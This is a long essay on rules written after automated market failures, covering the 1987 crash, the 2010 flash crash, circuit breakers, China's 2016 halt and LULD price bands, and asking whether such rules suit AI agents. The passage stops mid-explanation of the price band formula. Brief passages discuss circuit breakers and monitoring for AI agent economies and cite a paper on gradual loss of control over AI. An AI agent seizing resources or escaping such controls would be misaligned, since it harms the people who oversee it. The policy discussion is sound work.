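# Rules written after automated market failures, and whether they will hold for AI agents

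## The claim that rules written after failures keep later failures small

Financial markets run largely on software, which sometimes fails faster than anyone can react. US authorities changed the rules after the worst of these failures. They introduced halts in all share trading after the crash of 1987. They put price bands around single shares after the flash crash of 2010, in which leading share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. In the years around 2012, the year faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders, they tightened controls on trading firms and on exchanges' computer systems. Most of these changes came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.

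A *post-incident rule* is a binding rule that an authority adopts or changes because of a particular failure. A failure is *bounded* if its damage stops growing, in size and reach, before it disables the wider system. None of the failures above disabled the financial system. Some people conclude that post-incident rules keep automated failures small and will do the same for AI agents. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as placing orders or making payments, rather than only giving predictions or answers.

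### How a failure spreads in seconds

An exchange is a marketplace that matches orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a given number of shares or other securities, usually at a stated price or better. Investors usually send their orders through a broker. Unmatched orders stay in the order book, a list with the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell at the front. A market maker is a firm that always offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the small gap between its two prices. This usually lets investors trade at once. Brokers, investment funds and market makers all use trading algorithms, which are programs that choose the timing, price and size of orders.

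Trading links the prices of related assets in different markets. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of securities, such as all the shares in an index, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Traders keep the fund's price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. The same kind of trading keeps the price of index futures close to the index.

Suppose a stock trades at $40 and a faulty algorithm starts selling 50,000 shares at any price. The exchange matches the first few thousand with the best offer to buy, at $39.99, the next few thousand at $39.90, and so on down the order book. When the price reaches $39, other algorithms start selling too, because their owners set them to cut losses at that price. Market makers' programs cancel their offers to buy, since sudden heavy selling may mean that the sellers know something the market makers don't.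 With fewer offers left and more shares for sale, each further sale moves the price more than the last. Trading that links the stock to funds and futures then spreads the fall to securities the faulty program never touched, and no step requires anyone to make a decision.

On 6 May 2010, shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one cent and fully recovered within seconds, according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025). The one-cent price was a placeholder in the order book from a firm that had to post a price but did not expect anyone to trade at it.

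In that example one program is at fault, but a market can also fail when every program works as its owner intended. In *Computer trading and systemic risk*, written for the UK government, Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012) compared markets with nuclear plants. They treated a single algorithm, the collective behaviour of many algorithms, and behaviour across several trading venues as separate hazards that probably need separate protection. They suggested that a market could be built to tolerate one rogue algorithm, but wrote that protection against dangerous collective behaviour was "as yet un-designed".

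### The claim in four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Past automated failures in financial markets stayed bounded.
2. Authorities changed the rules after each of them.
3. Those changes are part of the reason why later failures stayed bounded.
4. The same process will work for failures that nobody has yet seen, including those of AI agents.

The first two premises hold up reasonably well against the record, but the claim that past failures stayed bounded needs qualifying. *The Global Financial Markets*, written for the UK government in 2011 by the computer scientist Dave Cliff and the software engineer Linda Northrop, records that the flash crash spilled over into currency markets, where exchange rates swung wildly and nobody had the power to cancel trades afterwards. The damage therefore reached well beyond shares, although it did not disable anything. The paper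 also places the crash in a longer line of financial failures, including the crisis of 2007–08, which brought down the investment bank Lehman Brothers and forced the US government to rescue the insurer AIG. That crisis was clearly not bounded, and the argument can exclude it only because bad loans, not software, drove it.

Rule changes are better documented for some failures than for others. Within two weeks of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, executives of the main exchanges testified at the U.S. Senate hearing *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). Within five weeks, the SEC had announced a pause in trading for any large share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. In November 2010 it approved the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, as the SEC Historical Society notes. But new rules have not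 followed every failure. Cliff and Northrop pointed to 1 September 2010, when the volume of quotes exceeded even the peak of 6 May and no authority opened an official investigation. The CFTC proposed a detailed rule on automated trading, Regulation AT, and then withdrew it. Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, objected that the rule "would have frozen in time a set of controls" drawn up in 2015, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted broad principles that leave the choice of controls to the exchanges.

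The third premise, unlike the others, is a claim about cause. To know that a rule kept a failure small, one has to know how large the failure would have grown without it, which cannot be observed. Comparing the years before and after a rule is unreliable because the market also changes in that time. Four years after the flash crash, a market participant told Markets Media that protections had improved and that "market anatomy is arguably more complex today". A better method is to compare securities under a rule with similar ones outside it. This is possible for the SEC's trading pause because it was introduced in stages, first for the 500 large companies in the S&P 500, then for the roughly one thousand in the Russell 1000, and then for all remaining shares. For some months, similar shares traded under different rules. Such comparisons can show how a rule affects ordinary disturbances in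 single shares, but they help much less with failures of the whole market, which are too rare to compare.

The damage may have stayed small for other reasons. Exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades, people stopped the machines, and in some cases one firm absorbed the loss, so it did not spread. Some failures may also have happened at a lucky time. Any of these could have limited the damage without a new rule, and on 6 May 2010 the exchanges were cancelling trades before the SEC had written one.

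The fourth premise is a forecast about *novel failure modes*, ways of failing that nobody had seen when the rules were written, and for those no record can exist. The premise also has a logical gap, because a rule written after an incident cannot limit that incident. Only the rules already in force apply to the first failure of any new kind, so learning from failures and rewriting the rules works only if that first failure is survivable for some other reason. Optimists therefore need rules written for old failures to help limit new ones. Whether those rules can depends on what sort of rules they are.

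### What a rule can do

A rule can stop a known cause of failure from recurring. Before 2010, market makers met their duty to quote at all times by entering placeholder prices, known as stub quotes, as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, published by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, explains that in November 2010 the SEC banned stub quotes and required market makers to keep their quotes within a reasonable range of the going price. Accenture should not trade at a cent again because of a stub quote. But the ban is a *cause-specific rule*, one that blocks a single known cause of failure, so it does nothing about failures that don't involve stub quotes.

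A rule can also limit the harm whatever the cause. The *limit up-limit down* (LULD) plan, which exchanges rolled out in 2013 and 2014, keeps each share's trades inside a price band that moves with the market, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge. James Brigagliano, an SEC official, said its purpose was "to prevent trades at absurd prices" (quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*). The band works the same way for a typing error, a software fault or a panic. A rule like this is a *damage limit*. Another is the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all US share trading when a main index falls by a set amount in a day.

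A rule can also speed recovery. In June 2010 shares in the Washington Post Company jumped instantly from $460 to $919.18. The jump triggered the new single-share pause for the first time, and the exchanges cancelled the trades, which they attributed to an error. Fortune's *Circuit breakers yes but how about the market breakers* (2010) described the episode two weeks later. The pause stopped the price from rising further and gave people time to resolve the problem, and the cancellations returned the buyers and sellers to their earlier positions. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, stressed the pause's second benefit, saying it would "provide time for buyers and sellers to trade at rational prices".

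Of these, only the damage limit and the aid to recovery offer much against a new kind of failure, and only under certain conditions. A price band catches failures that move prices, but it would miss one that corrupts records or stops payments while prices stay calm. Bloomfield and Wetherilt observed that market controls depend on a few measurements, such as traded prices or message volumes. A nuclear plant's protection system is based on a systematic analysis of what can go wrong, and its designers state how often it may fail when needed and how often it may trip without cause, whereas markets had no formal equivalent. Bloomfield and Wetherilt also warned that people adapt to safety measures, which can make the gain smaller than the designers expected, and that traders adapt far faster than reactor operators.

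### Two readings of the record

Optimism about the new rules appeared within weeks of the flash crash. In *SEC administers a flash crash antidote* (June 2010), Colin Barr of Fortune described the SEC's hope by writing "There will never be another flash crash", but added that this meant one quite like the last. A decade later, the CFTC wrote that futures exchanges were addressing "most, if not all, of the electronic trading risks currently presented". The advocacy group Better Markets called that view unsupported, arguing that the flash crash and a later upheaval in oil futures had shown the exchanges' measures to be insufficient. Equally important, the CFTC's claim covered only current risks. Tarbert, who backed the CFTC's principles, said in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of the Final Rule* (2020) that sound regulation today might not be sound tomorrow.

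In 2011, Cliff and Northrop granted that the SEC's new halts would probably prevent an exact repeat of the Flash Crash. But they warned that the halts had also changed how the market behaved, in ways nobody yet understood, and that "the next Flash Crash could be lurking just around the corner". They compared this to the US space shuttle. After losing Challenger in 1986, NASA repaired the rubber seals that had failed, but in 2003 it lost Columbia because a piece of insulating foam had struck it. Foam had struck the shuttle on 64 earlier missions without disaster, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as routine maintenance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people take the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence that one is unlikely. The argument that future failures will be small because past ones were is open to the same criticism.

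They supported the charge by imagining the fall just before the New York market closed, when prices would have had no time to recover. Tokyo would have opened after the largest one-day drop in New York's history, with no explanation for it and in the middle of the Greek debt crisis. Traders there would have sold, followed by those in London and the rest of Europe. They thought only luck had prevented this. The scenario is conjecture, and the hours before Tokyo opened might have given exchanges time to cancel trades and calm their customers, but it does show that a failure can stay small for reasons unrelated to its rules. *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, in Nautilus, is more pessimistic still. It compares markets to earthquakes and avalanches, in which a small push sometimes sets off an extreme event. If that is right, banning the last trigger achieves little, because almost anything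 can be the next one.

Barr's SEC and its critics agree about failures that repeat an earlier one but differ about failures that take a new form. The debate on AI has the same split. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are hopeful. They argue that competition that drives safety down is an old problem and "highly amenable to well-understood regulatory interventions". Steamboats, mines, meatpacking and aviation all went through it, they say, until regulators made companies bear the cost of their accidents. They add that regulation would fail if firms adopted AI so fast that regulators arrived too late, or if one company grew so large that its failure took much else down with it. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they point out that society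 absorbed earlier waves of computer attacks by finding and patching flaws, though they concede that the transitions were "not smooth or painless". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead treats the flash crash as a warning. It uses the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control, since trading took years to automate and the collapse took minutes.

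Several proposals already extend circuit breakers to AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes them for economies in which AI agents trade with one another. The responses would range from higher fees or slower access for a few agents to a pause on all but essential activity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a similar device, modelled on stock markets, and compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the same possibility for agents that trade in financial markets. In *Agents of change* (2026), she noted that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, and that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

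These are all damage limits meant to be in place before a large failure. They therefore support one type of market rule, but not the practice of writing it only after an incident. Someone also has to decide what to measure, which is almost settled in share markets because everyone can see a share's price. For a population of agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching how fast transactions between agents multiply, whether one group is seizing an unusual share of resources, and how quickly agents create new tools. Nobody yet has the trading history to show what level of any of these should trigger a halt.

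## Market-wide trading halts since the 1987 crash

US stock exchanges adopted the market-wide circuit breaker, a halt on all trading, in 1988, but needed several attempts to find a workable trigger level. They have since changed its thresholds, the length of its halts and the index it follows. Most of these changes corrected faults in the rule itself rather than dealing with a new kind of market failure.

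### What failed on 19 October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%, and closed at 1,738. It had been falling since the previous Wednesday, after news of a large trade deficit and of a tax bill that hurt the shares of likely takeover targets. The news explains why prices fell, but not why they fell so fast. President Reagan asked a task force under the investment banker Nicholas Brady to find out. Its report, the Report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), became known as the Brady report.

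The task force attributed much of the crash's speed to program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once. Some large investors used a form of it called portfolio insurance, which relied on a model to reduce the proportion of a fund held in shares as prices fell. A fund whose target dropped from 80% in shares to 60% had to sell the difference at whatever price it could get. These sales pushed prices lower, which reduced the targets further and led to more selling. Portfolio insurers mostly sold index futures, which were cheaper to trade than shares. Arbitrage traders bought the discounted futures and sold the shares in New York, so the fall spread from one market to the other.

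On 19 October 1987, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of futures volume excluding market makers. One institution also sold 13 baskets of shares worth just under $100 million each before it stopped at about 2 p.m. Had the insurers followed their models, they would have sold much more, between $20 billion and $30 billion over a few days.

During the 1987 crash, the New York Stock Exchange received orders through an electronic system called DOT, which could not keep up. By about 2 p.m. arbitrage traders no longer trusted it to sell their shares promptly, and some withdrew. Futures then lost an important group of buyers, and their price fell far below the value of the shares. Investors who might have bought shares took the low futures price as a sign of worse to come, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter. According to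 Federal Reserve economist Mark Carlson's *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2007), the exchange was also reporting trades more than an hour late, so investors did not know whether their orders had gone through.

The financial system came closer to breaking down the next day. Clearinghouses stand between buyers and sellers and collect money from those whose positions have lost value. The one for Chicago's index futures had demanded about ten times the usual amount. Two large firms did not receive the $1.5 billion it owed them until after 3 p.m., and false rumours spread that it could not pay. The Federal Reserve had announced before the market opened that it would supply money to the financial system, and its officials telephoned the big New York banks to keep them lending. Citicorp's lending to securities firms, normally $200 million to $400 million, rose to $1.4 billion that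 day. In the afternoon a series of large companies said they would buy back their own shares, and the Dow closed up 102 points.

The Brady report said "far worse consequences" were a very real possibility had the Federal Reserve not acted. The 1987 crash was therefore contained without any rule on market-wide halts, mainly because the Federal Reserve stepped in and companies bought shares.

### What the Brady report proposed

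Trading had stopped in many places anyway. DOT had clogged, some shares had not opened, and telephone lines had jammed. At 12:15 p.m. on the Tuesday, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) suspended trading in index futures. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. The task force thought the suspension had helped because it stopped the portfolio insurers from selling futures and removed the discouraging futures price from view. But it had also seen the harm done when one market stopped and another did not. It concluded that exchanges should agree on halts beforehand rather than depend on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

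It gave three reasons for planned halts. A pause would give firms time to settle their debts and check that everyone could pay, and it would give cautious buyers time to work out what shares were worth. It would also warn large investors that they could not sell huge amounts in a few minutes, although portfolio insurance had assumed they could. The third reason is the most interesting because such a warning could help prevent a crash, not just slow one. If funds know that the market may close, they have less reason to adopt a strategy that depends on its staying open.

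Trading halts were one of the task force's five recommendations. The others were a single agency to oversee matters that cut across markets (it thought the Federal Reserve was well qualified for this), a unified clearing system, consistent rules on how much traders could borrow, and better records of who was trading. NYSE head John Phelan supported a single agency but did not endorse new circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel's Crash Analysis*. Two months after the report, the trade press was complaining that exchanges still made decisions without regard to related markets, as in WatersTechnology's *Exchanges Ignore Brady Plea For Intermarket Coordination*. The halts went ahead, but no single agency ever took charge.

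Market-wide trading halts had the advantage of not requiring agreement on what caused the crash, because a limit on the size of a fall could work whichever explanation was right. Carlson records that the SEC thought portfolio insurance had done serious damage, while the CME, after its own inquiry, called it only one of many sources of selling. Kalo Hineman, the acting chairman of the CFTC, said that the trading data did not fit the theory of a downward spiral between futures and shares.

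### The two rules of 1988

The NYSE's first response targeted one suspected cause of the crash. In February 1988 it proposed Rule 80A, the collar, which barred index arbitrage orders from DOT once the Dow had moved 50 points in either direction. In October it added a five-minute delay for program trades after a 12-point fall in S&P 500 futures. The Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998) shows how badly these rules aged. Fifty points was about 2.5% of the Dow in early 1988 but well under 1% by late 1997. The collar took effect about 130 times in the six years from 1990 to 1995 and about 310 times in 1997 alone, more than once per trading day on average.

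By then arbitrage also mattered less. It made up about 67% of program selling on 13 October 1989, when the Dow fell 6.9%, but only 8% during the main fall of 27 October 1997, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). SEC staff acknowledged that the collar itself may have caused part of the decline in arbitrage, but traders had also moved to other kinds of program trading, which the collar did not restrict. The NYSE abolished the collar in 2007.

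Rule 80B, also of October 1988, stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC had proposed these figures in May. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that the halts were for the rare occasions when markets seemed to be breaking down, and that he hoped never to see one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. The rule did not halt trading for nine years. Even in the fall of October 1989, the Dow lost only 191 points, though futures hit a separate limit, as Congress's auditors noted in GAO's *Assessment of SEC and CFTC Studies*.

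### How 250 points became a small fall

Rule 80B's weakness was that it measured falls in points rather than percentages. A fall of 250 points is 12.5% when the index stands at 2,000 but only about 3% when it stands at 8,000, and the Dow more than tripled in the nine years after the rule began. The levels below for 1988, 1996 and January 1997 are approximate, calculated from the percentages that regulators, exchanges and newspapers gave at the time.

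| Date | Level of the Dow | First halt | Share of the index | Second halt | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | about 2,100 | 250 points | 12% | 400 points | 19% |
| Late 1996 | about 6,100 | 250 points | 4.1% | 400 points | 6.6% |
| January 1997 | about 6,500 | 350 points | 5.4% | 550 points | 8.5% |
| 27 October 1997 | 7,715 | 350 points | 4.5% | 550 points | 7.1% |

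In the last row, the first trigger of 350 points was 4.54% of the Dow's previous close of 7,715.41. It would have had to be about 926 points to represent a 12% fall, as it did in 1988.

The rule's designers had foreseen this, and exchanges were supposed to revise the triggers periodically to keep them near 12% and 20%, as the Chicago Fed explained. The exchanges left them unchanged for more than eight years. In July 1996 they shortened the halts to 30 and 60 minutes, because better technology let markets handle large order imbalances faster, but kept the old triggers. Later that year the SEC pressed them to raise the triggers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*, and in January 1997 the exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points. This repaired the existing rule only partly, since it restored less than half of the original margin.

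### The first halt and the change to percentages

On 27 October 1997, amid worries about falling Asian markets, the Dow reached the first trigger at 2:36 p.m. and trading stopped for 30 minutes. Selling continued after trading resumed at 3:06, as CNNfn's *Dow's drop sparks curbs* (1997) reported. By 3:30 the index had reached the second trigger, which ended trading half an hour early. The Dow finished down 554 points, or 7.2%. The next morning it fell for half an hour or so and then rallied to close 4.7% up.

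The SEC staff who reviewed the day concluded that the halt should not have happened. The market had fallen as far as the first trigger on 11 days since 1945, and they found little sign that buyers had disappeared in a way that would justify stopping every market. They also thought that fear of an early close might have sped up the final fall. This would be an example of the magnet effect, in which prices move faster towards a halt threshold as traders rush to act before it. The SEC testified to Congress in 1998 that markets had been working efficiently when the halts began.

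In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point triggers with percentages. A fall of 10%, 20% or 30% in the Dow would halt trading, and the exchanges recalculated the corresponding number of points every quarter. The length of a halt depended on the time of day, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. caused no halt. The exchanges were fixing two faults in their own rule rather than responding to a new market failure. The point triggers had become smaller in percentage terms as the index rose, and the rule had closed the market early when there was no need.

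But the new version had its own weakness, which appeared 12 years later. During the flash crash on 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the fastest fall in years, and rebounded within minutes. The fall never reached 10%, and even if it had, trading would have continued, because after 2:30 only a 20% fall could trigger a halt. The rule also did not cover the most extreme damage, because an index averages over many shares and cannot show that a few of them are trading at a cent.

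The NYSE lists the resulting changes in a filing that the SEC published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021). From 2012 the rule followed the S&P 500, a broader index that also moves closely with the main futures contract. Falls of 7% and 13% halted trading for 15 minutes if they came by 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% closed the market for the day. Exchanges recalculated the thresholds daily. The flash crash was a new kind of event, and the SEC responded with new rules for single shares, but the crash also exposed problems with the old thresholds and timing of the market-wide rule. The NYSE wrote that "the pendulum has swung" from wide triggers to narrow ones and back, and that the industry had in effect split the difference with the 2012 figures.

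A fall like the one in May 2010 would probably have triggered a halt under the new thresholds. The halt might not have helped, because prices recovered within minutes without one, and a 15-minute stop might have frozen shares near their lowest prices.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

After a share crash in the summer of 2015, China's exchanges adopted a circuit breaker on the American model. It took effect on 1 January 2016 and lasted four trading days. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5% in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% move ended trading for the day.

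On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m. Trading stopped for 15 minutes, and minutes after it resumed the fall reached 7% and the market closed. The next two days passed without a halt. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. It reached 7% a minute or two after the pause, and the market closed before 10 a.m. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the mechanism from the following day. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the falls but had not had its intended effect. He said that some investors had traded early as the thresholds came near, which sped up the fall, and that the harm currently outweighed the benefit.

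The official explanation was thus the magnet effect, and China's thresholds made it likely. Once a 5% halt ended, the market had to fall only two more percentage points before it shut for the day, which left little room for anyone who still wanted to sell. The American triggers of October 1997 had been about two and a half points apart, and the exchanges later concluded that this narrow gap, together with the early close, may have added to the selling. By 2012 the first American trigger and the one that ended trading for the day were 13 points apart. China's thresholds were also within the range of its recent bad days, since the CSI 300 had fallen more than 7% on several days in 2015. Chinese regulators had adopted the idea of the American rule, but with two features that American exchanges had already tried and abandoned.

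### The halts of March 2020

In 2016 a subcommittee of an SEC advisory body cited the Chinese episode and suggested raising the first U.S. trigger from 7% back to 10%. The exchanges, which had repeatedly extended the 2012 rule on a trial basis, did not act on the suggestion. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in less than two weeks.

| Date in 2020 | Start of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
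|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked largely as its designers intended. Exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities on each day. But the CME did not receive the share markets' data feeds, so its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped the futures by hand about a minute late. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded during these delays, and options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late trades. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most companies in the index had completed their opening auctions.

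A working group of exchanges, regulators' staff and trading firms had begun to form before the crisis. Its review afterwards proposed changes only where it had found a specific defect, because the group feared unintended consequences. It asked for better testing and a backup reference price in case the index became unavailable. It also asked the CME to widen the overnight limit on futures from 5% to 7%, which the CME did in October 2020. A second group reported in March 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm, and that prices had shown no sign of being drawn toward the 7% threshold. However, exchanges and their members were judging their own rule, and they compared the four days with other periods, which doesn't show how those days would have gone without a halt.

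As in 1987, the effect of the trading halts in March 2020 is hard to separate from that of public money. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero on 15 March, but the S&P 500 still fell 12% the next day. On 17 March the central bank announced a lending facility and the index rose 6%, then fell through the 7% threshold again a day later.

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on five days between 1988 and 2020. Investors' worries about Asia drove the fall in 1997, and the pandemic drove the falls in 2020. The flash crash, the best-known automated failure of the period, did not trigger it. The thresholds have therefore been tested several times by bad news but never by a fault that spreads through trading programs. A fall caused by such a fault may be faster, and may end before an index has moved 7%.

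In July 2021 the NYSE asked the SEC to make the 2012 rule permanent, and the SEC approved the change in March 2022, leaving the thresholds the same. The exchange noted that the S&P 500 had fallen 7% below the previous close during the day only 16 times since 1962, so halts should remain rare. It also considered what would happen if the index failed. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the index separately at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but it had no completely independent backup. According to the SEC notice, the exchange acknowledged that the index "remains a single point of failure", and S&P Dow Jones Indices promised to have a separate body calculate it too.

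## Price bands for single shares since the 2010 flash crash

The market-wide circuit breaker could not protect single shares such as Accenture's on 6 May 2010, so the SEC and the exchanges wrote rules that apply to each share separately, first a trading pause and later a moving price band. They introduced the pause rule within weeks, months before investigators gave their explanation of the crash, which people still dispute.

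### The course of 6 May 2010

Shares had been falling all day on news of the Greek debt crisis, and many buyers were holding back. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index, worth more than $4 billion in total. Its algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to investigators quoted in Mother Jones (2010). The same investor had made a sale of this size within the previous year, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). That time it combined manual selling with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

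Tying sales to trading volume created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next. If other traders reacted by trading faster and volume reached 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no one new wanted to hold the contracts.

The early buyers of E-Mini futures in the 2010 flash crash included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. After that they traded largely with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. CFTC economists called this "hot potato volume". CFTC chairman Gary Gensler concluded that high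 volume in a volatile market is not a reliable sign that large orders will find buyers, as quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Meanwhile, arbitrage traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares and index funds, which carried the fall into the share market, much as in 1987.

At 2:45:28 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard at the CME paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds. The safeguard acts when further trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a given level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. The Institute for Financial Markets places the pause exactly at the futures' low of the day, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. This is the best evidence from that day that a safeguard already in force can limit the damage from a failure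 nobody had foreseen. But the evidence rests mostly on timing, and buyers might have returned at that price anyway.

The stop also protected only futures. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), investigators described two crises of liquidity, the ease with which traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. Liquidity vanished first in futures and then in single shares, where prices kept breaking down after futures had begun to recover. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after unusually large price moves so that staff could check the data. Each firm's precaution made sense, but together they emptied the order books, and sell orders were matched with the placeholder quotes. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The Dow was down nearly 1,000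 points at its lowest and closed down 348.

### The dispute over the cause

Staff at the two agencies finished their main report on 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash. They blamed the sale of the 75,000 contracts in an already unsettled market. They did not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. According to CNNMoney (2010), the company had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

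CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, replied that the sale was genuine hedging, meant to protect holdings the investor already had, and that its markets had worked properly all day. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that "there was no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (2010) he pointed out that bad news from Europe had unsettled the market and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers before the big order arrived. These accounts largely agree on what happened but differ on whether the order or the fragile market caused it. The investor's earlier, slower sale suggests that the order did so much harm only because it was both fast and placed on a bad day.

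*The Flash Crash*, a study that used the futures exchange's records of who made each trade, concluded that high-frequency traders, whom many people suspected, did not cause the crash. On 6 May they traded as they had on the three previous days, with small holdings and high volume, and they took up other people's offers more often than they supplied their own. The study instead found a large but brief imbalance between longer-term investors selling and buying. Other traders filled the gap, but only at a much lower price, until longer-term buyers came back. The finding that high-frequency traders behaved as usual does not show that they were harmless, since the same way of trading may do little damage on a calm day but deepen a fall on a bad one.

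In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. They accused him of placing large orders that he intended to cancel, so that other traders would think many people were waiting to sell. The CFTC alleged that his orders had contributed to the imbalance in the E-mini order book on 6 May 2010, the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. His plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not whether prices would have crashed without him. By the time he was charged, regulators had spent years writing and revising rules without knowing about him.

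### Fixes written before the cause was known

On 20 May 2010, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said the agency was working with exchanges on a limit to price moves in single shares "even as we work to understand the causes" of the crash, according to the SEC. Two days earlier, SEC and CFTC staff had published preliminary findings that listed possible causes, including placeholder quotes, orders to trade at any price, and exchange-traded funds, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

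The SEC introduced the single-share pause in June 2010, then approved clearer rules for cancelling trades, and in November banned placeholder quotes. On the evening of 6 May the exchanges had agreed to cancel trades at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, a cutoff they chose after the event. Sellers who had lost slightly less than that had to accept the loss. This practice also discouraged buyers, because someone who bought at a low price and quickly resold could have the purchase cancelled but still owe the shares. The new rules let traders know beforehand roughly which trades would stand.

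None of the three fixes dealt with the sell programme, and investors could still choose algorithms that ignored price. Yet when the main report came out, Schapiro said it reaffirmed the importance of what the SEC had already done (ThinkAdvisor, 2010). Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading complained to CNNMoney that the report contained no recommendations. An advisory committee made recommendations on 18 February 2011, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

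Schapiro's remark had some merit, though it may sound like an agency approving its own work. The pause and the cancellation rules respond to prices, whatever the cause, so nobody had to rewrite them when Sarao's case emerged. But rules written this early could limit the worst prices without making another crash less likely. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* welcomed the cancellation rules and price limits but drew a more important lesson from the loss of specialists, whom none of the quick fixes replaced. Specialists were dealers whom exchanges had once made responsible for keeping trading orderly.

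### How limit up-limit down works

The single-share pause of 2010 began only after a trade had already taken place at the wrong price, a weakness that became clear in the pause's first days, when it was triggered in the Washington Post's shares. In April 2011 the exchanges filed the limit up-limit down (LULD) plan, which blocks such trades. The SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012. The exchanges phased it in between 8 April 2013 and 24 February 2014 (SEC, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment*, 2017). The plan became permanent in April 2019.

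The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the mechanism. Two data processors, which combine prices from all US exchanges, calculate a reference price for each share. This is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. They replace the old reference price after 30 seconds, but only if the new one differs by at least 1%. The band then follows from a simple formula:

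Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

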